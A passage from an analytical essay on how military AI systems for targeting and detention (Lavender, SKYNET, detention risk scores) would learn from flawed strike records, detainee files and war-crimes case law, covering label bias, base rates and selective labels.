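For *The Uncounted* (2017), published in The New York Times Magazine, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They interviewed survivors and local officials, photographed bomb fragments and compared satellite images. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, while the coalition's own figures implied about one in 157, a rate some 31 times lower. Khan and Gopal worked in a few places that Islamic State had held, most of them inhabited, so their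 rate may be too high for the campaign as a whole, but their choice of places is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Khan's second investigation for the newspaper, in December 2021, drew on more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties and on her visits to dozens of the sites. She described strikes based on faulty intelligence and wrote that the military had rarely spoken to survivors for its assessments. None of the records she obtained contained a finding of wrongdoing. A spokesman for US Central Command replied that mistakes happen even with the best technology, and that the military tries to learn from them.

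A developer who trains a model to forecast civilian harm will probably label a strike "no civilian harm" if the file records none. The model then learns a lower risk than the real one:

learned risk = real risk × share of the harmful strikes that the records show as harmful

If the share were the same everywhere, one could estimate it from a sample and correct the forecasts. But it depends on whether anyone was there to report the deaths, and on whether the military believed them. The figures in this table are invented:

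| | Strikes in villages | Strikes in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strikes that killed civilians | 400 | 200 |
| Share of those in the records | 5% | 50% |
| Recorded as harmful | 20 | 100 |
| Real risk | 40% | 20% |
| Risk that the model learns | 2% | 10% |

A village strike is actually twice as likely as a city strike to kill civilians, but the model forecasts a risk five times higher for the city. If each harmful strike kills four people on average, the real expected toll is 1.6 deaths in the village and 0.8 in the city, while the model forecasts 0.08 and 0.4. Article 57 requires planners to choose the less dangerous of two similar objectives, and planners who relied on this model would choose the village. A lawyer assessing the village strike with a forecast twenty times too low might well find the harm proportionate.

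The United States at least assessed many of its reported casualties. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior fighters in the Gaza war that began in 2023, to save time. They said they often did not know how many civilians a strike had killed, or whether the intended target was among the dead. The air force told them whether the building had blown up. A system trained on those files could not learn about civilian harm from the outcomes of the strikes, because nobody recorded that harm.

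The records would still contain the estimates made before each strike, but the sources criticised these as well. They said software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the proportion of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half had left, a house that normally held ten people counted as holding five. The army did not watch the houses to check. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there together. A model trained on these estimates would reproduce the formula, including the assumption that families who leave home do not move in with their neighbours.

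It is also difficult to label the dead as civilians or fighters. Just Security mentions records showing that American officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". If a developer converts "unknown" to "not civilian", a strike that killed six unidentified men is counted as causing no civilian deaths. Converting it to "civilian" would be closer to Article 50, but some of the men were probably fighters. It would be better to leave the label open and train only on cases that investigators have resolved, although those are unlikely to be typical.

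### Who counted as a Hamas operative?

Unlike the Gospel, which concerns buildings, a second Israeli system called Lavender concerns people. The main source on it is *Lavender*, Abraham's (2024) investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. His six sources were anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI to select targets. They said developers trained Lavender on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system then looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Fortune (2024), summarising the investigation, lists photographs, mobile phone data, communication patterns and social media connections among the inputs.

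One source, who had worked with the data science team that trained the system, objected that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. It had included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whose staff he did not regard as militants. Another source asked whether the term covered a man who helps Hamas without pay, or one who left years ago. Working for a ministry that an armed group controls does not make someone a fighter under the law. As Just Security notes, membership of a suspect network isn't enough either, because a civilian becomes a lawful target largely through what he does.

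Such labels also affect people who never received them. Suppose that rescue workers make many short calls to each other when a bomb falls and travel towards the explosion. If their examples are labelled "operative", training raises the weights on both habits. This also raises the scores the system gives to ambulance drivers, doctors and journalists, although none of them were in the training data. The source himself argued that, even if one thought the employees deserved to be killed, training on their communication profiles would make the system more likely to select civilians.

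Abraham also reports that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved the general use of its lists. The sample was large enough, since with 300 people an observed error rate of 10 per cent would be accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points. But the error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. If they used the same loose idea of affiliation as the team that made the labels, they would have counted a policeman on the list as a success. Suppose that 15 of every 100 people selected were police or civil defence workers whom the checkers passed as affiliated. Then only 75 would be fighters, and the legally relevant error rate would be 25 per cent.

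The error rate also depends on the threshold. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that when it defined an operative more broadly, the machine produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. The sample's ten per cent error rate would mean 3,700 errors only if that list was made with the same threshold as the sample. The rate on a longer list would probably be worse.

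Better labels would not have removed all the errors. According to B., the most common mistake happened when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and the system followed the phone. The sources said the only check on junior targets was to make sure the target was male, which took about 20 seconds. That check would not have caught this mistake, because the person who now had the phone was also male.

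The IDF rejects most of this. In a statement on 3 April 2024, quoted by The Washington Times, it denied using an AI system to pick out "terrorist operatives" or predict who is one. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts" and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. It also denied to Abraham that a "kill list" existed.

The denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer had already said in public. AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an archive copy of Abraham's report, quotes a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a system that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants on a list, and said that his unit had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. He explained that staff rank the results and set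 a threshold, and stressed that people make the final decisions. The IDF therefore very likely had software that scored people by their resemblance to known militants.

The other claims are less certain. The one about civil defence workers in the training data comes from a single anonymous person, though he was in a position to know. The Guardian ran a similar story on the same day, but Abraham had given it the accounts of the same six officers, so it adds little independent support. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two sides' accounts agree in part, and that the main issue is what happened after the software produced a name. A military's written rules could require independent verification while its officers spent 20 seconds on a target, and outsiders can't check whether officers followed the rules, or how often.

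### Seven phones and 55 million

SKYNET, an American system, is much better documented. The Intercept (2015), an American news site, published slides that Edward Snowden had leaked from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. The slides, most of which date from 2012, describe an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders using mobile phone records from Pakistan. The analysts had data on where phones went, how they were used and which other phones they contacted, but no recordings of what anyone said. They looked for habits such as frequent changes of SIM card, overnight trips and accepting only incoming calls.

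The positive examples were seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards, all linked to known couriers. For the negatives, the analysts drew 100,000 random phones from Pakistan and assumed none belonged to a target. Their first method, which measured how close every other phone was to the average of the couriers' habits, performed poorly. They then used a random forest, which builds many small decision trees, each applying a series of tests to a phone, and combines their results into a score.

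The analysts tested the program by leaving out one of the seven, training it on the other six and the random phones, and looking at the score of the one left out. They repeated this for each of the seven. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the program raised a false alarm on 0.18 per cent of the random phones. The analysts then added more positive examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent, at a threshold that again missed half of the couriers.

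The extra examples carry a proxy label, since a phone number can appear in a report about couriers because it belongs to a courier, a courier's dentist or a man whom an informant wanted to harm. The analysts also chose numbers with interesting travel, so they used one of the program's features to decide who was a positive example. One of the other measures on the slides got slightly worse, falling from about 1/10 to 1/14. It averages one divided by each held-out courier's position in the ranking, so higher is better.

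Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said in a much-quoted criticism that if the NSA had used the same records to train and test the model, its assessment of the fit was "completely bullshit". Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports his remark and adds that the NSA did not appear to have used new data. This is not quite right for the couriers, since the slides show that the analysts held each one out. It may be right for the random phones, because the slides mention 100,000 for training and 100,000 for testing, and it is unclear from them whether these were different phones. The more basic weakness is that there were only seven couriers. A single courier shifts the miss rate by 14 percentage points, and if the seven worked for the same network, the one left out was not truly new to the program.

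Suppose, though, that the rates were accurate. The analysts ran the program on about 55 million phones. A false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent would put 55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000 innocent phones above the threshold, and a rate of 0.008 per cent would put 4,400 there. The number of real couriers among the flagged phones depends on how many couriers there are in the country, which is called the base rate. Nobody knows the base rate, so the table shows results for two guesses, both assuming that the program misses half of the couriers.

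| Couriers' phones among the 55 million (assumed) | Found | False alarms at 0.18% | Share of flagged phones that are couriers' | False alarms at 0.008% | Share of flagged phones that are couriers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% | 4,400 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% | 4,400 | 10% |

Even in the most favourable case, nine out of ten flagged phones belong to people who aren't couriers, although a phone above the stricter threshold is thousands of times more likely to be a courier's than one picked at random. Couriers are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces more false alarms than true finds. The problem is smaller with tanks on a battlefield, where a fair share of the large metal objects are tanks. It applies fully to any system that scores a whole population. Lavender reportedly scored nearly everyone in Gaza, where fighters are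 less rare than couriers in Pakistan but still a small minority.

Judging by the slides, the NSA's analysts examined the top of the ranking rather than treating every phone above the threshold as a courier's. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. The NSA described this in the slides as a sign of being "on the right track". It is some evidence that the program found people who interested the NSA, but those people weren't all couriers. The Intercept notes that the visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's spy agency.

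The highest-scoring phone on the route between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed bin Laden. A journalist who covers al-Qaeda travels to meet its members, so his phone moves much as a courier's does. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and gives a watch-list number, so someone had labelled him a member before SKYNET scored him. He absolutely denies being one, and the presentation contains no evidence that he was. The analysts used him to show what the program could do. If the watch list was wrong, they were counting an error as a success, and their test could not have detected it.

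It is not known whether anybody died because of SKYNET. Ars Technica suggested that the NSA program might be used to pick targets for drone strikes, and people who believe this can cite a remark by Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, that "we kill people based on metadata". Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether SKYNET's output was used in targeting at all. Just Security considers it unlikely that the program chose targets alone, and more likely that analysts used such tools as one source among several. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the results. It is plausible that the agency wanted to follow couriers to their leaders rather than kill them, since the CIA had found bin Laden by tracking a courier. The 99,000 figure is therefore a count of false alarms, and nothing in the slides supports treating it as a count of victims.

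### What speaks for campaign records

Despite these faults, strike records have advantages that are hard to get elsewhere. The first is that they supply more cases than any panel of lawyers could write from scratch. JINSA counts more than 1,500 targets that the IDF destroyed or damaged in 2021, each with its own intelligence, and the American campaign against Iran produced many more within a month.

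Records of past campaigns are also realistic. They contain outdated photographs, informants who contradict each other, and gaps where a drone had to leave to refuel. People who invent scenarios tend to supply the facts needed to answer the legal question, and a system trained on such complete cases may not be able to handle a file in which half of those facts are missing.

Unlike invented examples, records of real strikes can also be checked against the places and people involved. Khan could show that the Pentagon had misjudged particular strikes because its assessments named places she could visit. If a model trained on real files gives strange recommendations, an auditor can trace similar cases and ask the people involved what they knew. This depends on access, which armies rarely give to outsiders. The Pentagon's files became public only after a journalist fought for them.

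B. also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". Tired and grieving people do make bad decisions, but a system learns from whatever decisions it is given. Abraham's sources described the atmosphere after 7 October as vindictive and the rules as very lenient. A model trained on approvals from those weeks would repeat them, and its users might mistake its lack of anger for impartiality.

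Opinio Juris makes a narrower case for such tools. Lists from Lavender and the Gospel could be a useful starting point, much like results from a specialised search engine, if enough analysts then examined every name and place. Without that review, a faulty label can lead to a family being killed rather than just wasting an analyst's time.

### Possible repairs

Some of the faults have fairly obvious remedies. The ones below are proposals, since none has published evidence that it works in a military system.

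The cheapest option is to keep the records of rejected targets, since storage costs little and the analysts have already done the work. But each file must include the reason for the rejection. A system should learn different things from "not a military objective", "too many civilians", "no aircraft available" and "the ambassador objected", and only the first two concern the law. Each file should also list the policy limits in force that day, so that developers can identify refusals that followed from a temporary cap and exclude them when they train a model on legal judgements.

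Armies also need to record decisions to call off or delay an attack. When a pilot sees children and breaks off, or a planner waits until the workers have gone home, the records may show only that the strike happened later or not at all. These decisions are among the best examples of precautions that an army has. They also tend to be better explained than approvals, because someone usually has to say why a planned attack did not take place.

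To measure civilian harm, an army could send investigators to a random sample of strike sites instead of waiting for complaints. If they visited 200 sites and found civilian deaths at 40, the real rate for the campaign would be about 20 per cent, give or take 5.5 points. That would show that a recorded rate of 1 per cent was far too low. To correct the gap between villages and cities, they would need a separate sample for each. Hospital records, relatives' testimony and journalists' findings could cover some of the sites that investigators can't reach. The method still fails where the enemy holds the ground or bodies remain under rubble. It also covers only the strikes that took place, so nobody learns how many civilians a cancelled strike would have killed. This problem, known as selective labels, is worse in detention.

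Labels on people should record what someone did and how the army knows. Separate fields for "carried a rifle on this date", "received a salary from this ministry" and "used a phone that had belonged to a fighter" would let a lawyer see that a civil defence worker had been classed with a gunner. These fields would also shrink the training set, because an army probably couldn't fill in the first one for most people on a list of 37,000. SKYNET's analysts faced the same choice between a small training set and weaker evidence. They had seven phones, and they added numbers from reports that contained the word "courier".

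## What would a detention system learn from records of past detainees?

Records of detainees ought to be fuller than records of air strikes, because soldiers can question captured people, take their fingerprints and review their cases more than once. They are also numerous, since the United States detained at least 150,000 people in Afghanistan and Iraq, as Deeks notes in *Predicting Enemies*. She suggests that American forces might have made better decisions about whom to release if they had kept accurate information on the tens of thousands of people they held and released in Iraq between 2003 and 2009, and had built algorithms from it. But those algorithms would have needed labels showing which detainees were dangerous, and the available records don't quite provide them.

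### What the files contain

The earliest document is the capture report. In Iraq, units sent each suspect to their brigade's holding cells with a packet of sworn statements and photographs of evidence, according to War on the Rocks, a defence website. Almost a third went back to the unit for release because the evidence was too thin, and the rest went on to a camp at Baghdad airport. Interrogators then interviewed each new arrival, took basic biographical details, and assessed how much he knew and how willing he was to cooperate, according to *Detention Operations in Iraq* (Bill, 2010). Bill, a US Navy lawyer, worked on detention there in 2007 and 2008, when the coalition held more than 26,000 people at the peak.

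A capture report can contain good factual evidence, such as a photograph of a rifle in a man's house. But the soldiers who detained him write the report, and they often have more urgent concerns than data. Deeks mentions a team in Iraq that tried to use algorithms against roadside bombs. The team relied on troops to record the bombs, and the troops understandably put their own survival first.

Biometric databases are much larger. In her post for the Lieber Institute, Pejic adds that the American military enrolled roughly two million Iraqis, besides the almost nine million people recorded in Afghanistan. A fingerprint on a bomb component is strong evidence of what someone did, but merely being in the database isn't evidence of anything, and a match with a watchlist shows only that somebody had already put the person on it. Such records can also endanger the people in them. After the Taliban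 took over Afghanistan in 2021, its fighters reportedly used the American-built databases to find, and then detain or execute, former members of the security forces.

Review boards come closest to answering the legal question, but they applied different standards. In Iraq, the standard was "imperative reasons of security", which Bill traces to a letter attached to a United Nations resolution. At Guantánamo, the American detention camp in Cuba, the Pentagon told its boards in 2004 to consider whether a detainee remained a threat, or whether there was "any other reason" to keep him in the interest of the United States and its allies. In Afghanistan, the boards also assessed a detainee's potential for rehabilitation and reconciliation. If a developer pools these decisions under the label "continue to detain", some men will have that label for reasons other than the danger they posed.

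Release decisions are no easier to interpret. From January 2009, an agreement with Iraq required the United States to release its existing detainees unless the Iraqis could charge them with a crime. A man whom a board had judged an imperative threat in December could therefore go free the next year without anyone changing their mind about him. Bill also recalls that the general in charge of detention and the general in charge of the combat troops sometimes had conflicting interests over release policy.

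### What counts as returning to the fight

Instead of copying the boards, a developer could use what people did after their release. The best-known public figures concern Guantánamo, and come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Summary of the Reengagement of Detainees Formerly Held at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba*, declassified in June 2025, gives these totals as of October 2024:

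| | Transferred before 22 January 2009 | Transferred since then | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detainees transferred | 532 | 207 | 739 |
| Confirmed of reengaging | 122 (22.9%) | 15 (7.2%) | 137 (18.5%) |
| Suspected of reengaging | 79 (14.8%) | 18 (8.7%) | 97 (13.1%) |

"Confirmed" means that a preponderance of information identifies a specific former detainee as directly involved in terrorist activities. The information may be biometric, such as a fingerprint or a conclusive photographic match, or it may be reliable, verified or well-corroborated intelligence. "Suspected" requires only a plausible report, which may be unverified or come from a single source. A developer who counts only confirmed cases as positive will get a rate of 18.5 per cent, which rises to 31.7 per cent if suspected cases are added. The Long War Journal's *Estimated number of Guantanamo recidivists continues to rise*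 (2016) combined the two groups and reported a rate of about 30 per cent.

Neither word implies that the man attacked anyone. ODNI's definition of terrorist activity includes attacks, but also active membership of a terrorist organisation, financing, recruiting and helping to move people or materiel. It excludes anti-American propaganda and conversations with former associates about harmless matters. The definition suits an intelligence agency but does not match the test for internment, because some members of a group may do nothing that makes it imperative to lock them up. The word "reengaging" also implies that each man had engaged in terrorist activity before his capture, which may not be true of all 739.

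The negative labels are even less reliable. An earlier edition, ODNI (2012), counted 92 confirmed cases among the 532 early transfers as of the end of 2011. By October 2024, the count for the same group had risen to 122. A developer who trained a system in 2012 with "not confirmed" as the negative label would therefore have labelled at least 30 men as having stayed out of the fighting, though ODNI later listed them as confirmed. Some may have joined in only after 2011. But American officials told The Long War Journal that nobody tracks all the former detainees, and activity also takes time to appear in the reports. A fairer label would cover a fixed period, such as the five years after each release, and would leave out anyone who had not been tracked.

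The large difference between the two groups in the table has several possible causes. Those who left later have had less time to be caught, and officials may have chosen them differently. Since January 2009, every transfer agreement has also included security assurances from the receiving country, and ODNI thinks that enforcing the conditions has probably deterred many people. A system trained on the later group would underestimate the risk from someone released without such conditions. Custody itself can also affect the outcome. Deeks cites news reports that many people who later joined Islamic State had spent time in American detention in Iraq, where some were radicalised. If a detainee was radicalised in custody, the label "returned to the fight" partly reflects the effect of detention.

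### The outcomes that nobody can observe

Even with perfect tracking, an army would learn only about the people it released. This problem is called selective labels, a name from 2017 research on bail by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) quotes them as saying that the observed outcomes are "themselves a consequence of the existing choices of the human decision-makers". When a judge releases a defendant, the court can see whether he turns up for trial or commits another crime, but nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

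*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes this as

*Y* = *D* × *Y*\*

where *Y*\* is 1 if the person would offend when released, *D* is 1 if he was released, and *Y* is what the records show. For everyone in custody *D* is 0, so *Y* is 0 as well, however dangerous he is. A careless developer who reads that 0 as "harmless" will teach the system that the people whom boards most wanted to hold are the safest.

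Suppose an army captures 1,000 people, holds 700 and releases 300, and 30 of those released later take part in an attack. All these numbers are invented. The records show a rate of 10 per cent, but only among those released. The rate that the army would have seen if it had released everybody depends on the other 700:

| Assumption about the 700 who were held | Attackers among all 1,000 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
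| None would have attacked | 30 | 3% |
| They would have attacked at the same rate as those released | 100 | 10% |
| They would have attacked at three times that rate | 240 | 24% |
| All would have attacked | 730 | 73% |

The records are compatible with every row. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is 70 percentage points, which is the share of captives whom the army held. Collecting more cases would not narrow it. With 100,000 captives in the same proportions, the range would still run from 3 to 73 per cent. If the army had also missed half of the attackers among those it released, the true number would be 60, and the range would be 6 to 76 per cent.

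A developer could raise the lower limit to 10 per cent, leaving the upper limit unchanged, by assuming that the people the boards held were at least as dangerous as those they released. But that takes for granted that the boards' decisions were good, when the system might help an army find out whether they were.

The problem is worse when the board knew something that isn't in the file. Suppose soldiers capture 100 men with batteries and electrical wire. The board releases ten who convince it that they are electricians, and holds the other 90. None of the ten attacks anyone. The files record the wire but not what the men told the board, so the system learns that men with wire never attack, and it will recommend releasing the next bomb-maker. Training on more such files would make it more confident in this mistake.

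### Partial remedies from bail research

Some of the bail research relies on differences in leniency between judges. If the court assigns cases more or less by chance, a strict judge and a lenient one see similar defendants. The lenient judge releases some people whom the strict judge would have jailed, so researchers can observe what those people do when they are free. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reviews several methods of this kind.

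In the invented case, suppose a second, more lenient board reviews another 1,000 captives, similar to the first group. It releases 600, of whom 90 later attack. If it had released all 1,000, between 9 and 49 per cent would have attacked, depending on how many of the 400 it held would have done so. The same range applies to the first group because the two are alike. If the lenient board would have released everyone the strict one released, its 300 extra releases account for 60 extra attackers, a rate of 20 per cent. An army could use that figure in deciding whom to release next. It would still learn nothing about the 400 captives the lenient board held, and the method fails if that board got easier cases or sat in a quieter month.

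Some defendants would not be released by any judge. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. The usual statistical corrections assume that everyone had some chance of release, so they do not work for such people. One proposal is to fill in the missing labels where several decision-makers consistently agree. In detention, this would mean labelling a man "dangerous" if every board would have held him. That may be reasonable for someone caught planting a bomb. But the label still only records the boards' opinion, and if they all share a prejudice against a tribe, their agreement will be treated as proof that its members are dangerous.

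*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) calls such labels indeterminate and says that identifying them takes expertise in the relevant field. For detention, the honest option is often to leave the label blank. The system should then give no score to anyone who resembles only people the army has never released.

Selective labels also affect tests of a finished system. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the test data come from the same decisions that the new system is supposed to improve. If the system recommends holding someone and the board releases him, the army can later see which of them was right. If the system recommends release and the board holds him, the army can't find out. Officials have the same problem, because they hear about it when a man they released kills soldiers, but they don't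 learn that a man they kept in custody for three years was harmless.

The law requires the detaining state to show that internment is necessary, so the state cannot intern 700 people on the ground that nobody knows what they would do.

### The portability trap

Since military data are poor, an army might prefer to start from a civilian risk score. Deeks describes a New York study in which researchers trained an algorithm on the records of more than 500,000 defendants, tested it on 200,000 others, and found that it predicted offending on bail better than the judges did. The records gave each defendant's age, criminal history and current charge, and showed whether the police had arrested him again before the case ended.

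In her later post, Deeks warns against simply transferring such a tool to a war. She uses the term "portability trap", from work by Venkatasubramanian and his colleagues, for the failure to see that an algorithm designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. Civilian scores rely heavily on past convictions, which require significant evidence, and even an arrest requires probable cause. The labels in civilian data are still imperfect, because an arrest is only a proxy for a crime. But Pejic observes that most detainees in armed conflict have no police or court record available to the army holding them, so the algorithm would depend on intelligence reports and behavioural proxies. She concludes that the risk factors for criminal detention and for internment are not interchangeable.

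Tess Bridgeman, an American national security lawyer, doubts in *The viability of data-reliant predictive systems in armed conflict detention* (2019) that a usable model is possible during a war. Such models work best with large amounts of data, often from one area over a long period, but alliances shift during a war. Deeks gives the example of the Mahdi Army in Iraq, which she says fought the United States only opportunistically, unlike al-Qaeda. Membership in the Mahdi Army might predict attacks one year but very little the next, after a truce.

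Bridgeman adds that before developers can begin, they need to know whether the army was right to detain the people in its files. This is hardest to establish for those who were not a threat, because an army rarely investigates a captive in order to clear him. A court can at least acquit a defendant, although an acquittal does not prove innocence. The people whom American units in Iraq released for lack of evidence are unreliable negative examples, because thin evidence is compatible with both guilt and innocence. If the units also threw away the packets, the developers would again be missing negative examples.

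Deeks thinks that detention algorithms could work particularly well for Israel, because its forces probably have extensive information on almost everyone they capture. That information would improve the system's inputs, but more surveillance before capture does not reveal what a detainee would have done if he had been free. Bridgeman does not rule out that the technology could be useful one day. She asks whether it would be more accurate, cheaper or faster than existing review boards, and there is no public evidence yet that it would.

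### Must internment rest on a person's own conduct?

Better data would not resolve every objection. EJIL: Talk!'s *GC IV*, a post on the ICRC's updated commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, explains that the internment of a civilian must be based on the serious threat that the person's own activity poses, and that the authorities must decide each case individually. Fighting clearly counts as such a threat. Gathering operational intelligence, financing particular military operations or training people for them may also count.

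A risk score is based on what other people did. Suppose that 100 released men shared eight characteristics with a new captive, and 30 of them later attacked. A score of 0.3 may be accurate for the group, but the board cannot tell from it whether the captive is more like the 30 who attacked or the 70 who did not. Lorna McGregor, a specialist in human rights law, takes this objection further than the people Deeks had spoken to. In *The need for clear governance frameworks on predictive algorithms in military settings* (2019), she argues that algorithms cannot offer individualised decisions at all, because they find correlations rather than causes. In her view, a detention decision made by an algorithm alone would violate human rights law.

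Deeks replies that an algorithm may predict better than an unaided officer. That would be hard to prove because the data have selective labels, meaning that they don't show what the people kept in custody would have done if released.

She also expects officials to treat the score as guidance, so that they can still consider things it leaves out, such as a detainee's remorse. McGregor is less confident that they will, because an officer who releases someone against a high score knows he may have to answer for any attack that follows, and he may not understand the software well enough to explain why he disagreed. Some people have told her that soldiers would defer to the score less than civilian judges do, because soldiers are used to risk. She thinks armies should keep checking whether this is true.

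Deeks's best reply is that judges already compare defendants with earlier ones. Any forecast of behaviour relies on generalising, and experience of other bombers is why we believe that a man who planted a bomb may plant another. But that generalisation starts from something the man did, unlike one about his tribe or his cousins. Developers could meet much of the objection by using only features that describe the detainee's own conduct. This would probably make the forecasts less accurate, since associations carry some information. A board could also decide, before seeing any score, whether the detainee had done anything that could justify internment, and consult the forecast only if he had.

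The detainee also has to be able to answer the case against him. Hackett and Comninos, two ICRC specialists on detention and law, wrote in November 2025 that an internee may face a double black box, in which the authorities may not understand how the system reached its recommendation and may also withhold what they do know for military reasons. A man accused of being at a launch site on 3 May can name people who saw him elsewhere, but he has no way to dispute a score based on how several thousand strangers behaved. Hackett and Comninos think a system that can't give internees meaningful reasons is unlikely to comply with the law.

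### Can software learn humane treatment?

The law also governs detention. Pejic calls humane treatment "vague by design" and thinks nobody should define it, because what counts as humane depends on the context. For example, a guard who leaves a detainee alone for a day may be respecting his grief or punishing him.

Prison records would make poor training labels for a detention system. Guards who beat a detainee seldom write it down, and detainees who fear a second beating don't complain. If a developer labelled treatment "humane" whenever there was no complaint, the labels would likely be least accurate in the most brutal camps.

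Much of the law on the treatment of detainees is specific. More than sixty articles of the Fourth Geneva Convention regulate the conditions of civilian internment. Software could check whether a sick detainee saw a doctor, whether his letters went out and whether his family received word of him. Developers could write most of these checks as rules, without training data. The checks would be useful for flagging violations, though a camp could pass every one and still humiliate the people inside. Hackett and Comninos insist that no algorithm should filter out a cry of pain or a plea for medical help as background noise. A system that learned from guards who had ignored such pleas could easily do so.

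Hackett and Comninos report the ICRC's position that people must make the legal determinations, because the law binds people and the states or armed groups they represent. The ICRC accepts that software may generate recommendations for them. This is the ICRC's interpretation of the law rather than a court's ruling, but it carries weight because of the organisation's role in detention. Hackett and Comninos also reject the assumption that AI is inherently impartial. They suggest testing a system in live operations while hiding its output from the people who decide, so that experts can review the results without any risk to detainees. Such a test could expose strange recommendations, but it could not show what the people still in custody would have done if released.

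They also describe a legal version of the portability trap, in which a system trained in one setting is used in another where different law applies. Prisoners of war are not serving a sentence, and the Third Geneva Convention entitles them to move freely within the camp. A system trained to manage movement in a high-security prison might report every group of prisoners crossing the yard as a disturbance, and a commander who acted on those reports would lock up people who have a right to be outside.

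## What can prosecutions and investigations teach about lawful conduct?

Strike files and detention records show what an army decided. Judges and investigators ask whether such a decision was lawful, and they usually explain their answer. In a judgment, they name the rule, set out the facts they accept and apply the rule to them, after lawyers for both sides have had a chance to challenge the evidence. The trial judgment against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina has more than 2,600 numbered paragraphs, and the judges treated some testimony with a care that most annotators would not match. According to the ICTY's appeal judgment, the trial judges noted that many witnesses to the shelling of one town had little artillery training and could have mistaken explosions outside the town for explosions inside it, so the judges relied on those witnesses only alongside other evidence.

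Records of prosecutions and investigations cover very few attacks, and those attacks are far from typical. The records would make excellent training data if they covered a fair sample.

### How a case reaches a court

A court can hear cases only about the crimes and conflicts that states have placed under its authority. The ICTY, which convicted Galić, dealt only with the former Yugoslavia. For decades after the trials that followed the Second World War, prosecutors brought few cases about international crimes anywhere, according to *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* (Wells, 2025).

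Politics also affects which cases are brought. After 1945, Allied prosecutors in occupied Germany could use hundreds of tons of captured documents, but no tribunal tried the Allies for bombing German and Japanese cities. One of the American tribunals at Nuremberg described bombing a city as legitimate warfare, despite the civilian deaths it causes. Hitoshi Nasu, who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, writes in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* (2025) that bombing civilians to break their morale is no longer accepted as lawful warfare. A developer who took labels from the trials of the 1940s would teach a system that such bombing is still allowed.

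Evidence is scarce even when a court has authority. Wells explains that soldiers may have only five to ten minutes at a site, and that armies classify almost everything they collect. The officials who could release it have strong reasons to be cautious, and if an ally supplied the material, they normally need the ally's permission. An air strike usually destroys the evidence of how the enemy used a building. The most important evidence, the intelligence the commander had, stays in the attacker's files. But when soldiers shoot prisoners at close range, the bodies may be enough to show that the victims weren't fighting. Case law is therefore probably more informative about executions than about air strikes, although a targeting system has more need of guidance on air strikes.

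Prosecutors then choose the cases they can win. Carla Del Ponte, the ICTY's prosecutor, told IWPR, a news service that covered the tribunal, that she could issue indictments only with evidence that would stand up beyond reasonable doubt. According to the ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), her office also considered whether the suspect was someone "who merits prosecution in the international forum". Choosing cases this way is a sensible use of limited resources, but it excludes the doubtful cases on which an officer would most want advice.

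### Three bands of conduct

An attack can be lawful, a breach of the law of armed conflict that isn't a crime, or a war crime. In the second case, the state is responsible for the breach and may owe compensation, but no individual is guilty of a crime. The examples in this table are invented.

| Band | Example | Label, if only convictions count as unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Staff verify an arms depot, wait until the street is empty, and strike it | Lawful |
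| Unlawful but not criminal | Staff bomb a clinic because nobody compared its coordinates with the list of protected sites | Lawful |
| Criminal | A commander orders his gunners to shell a crowded market | Unlawful if a court convicts him, otherwise lawful |

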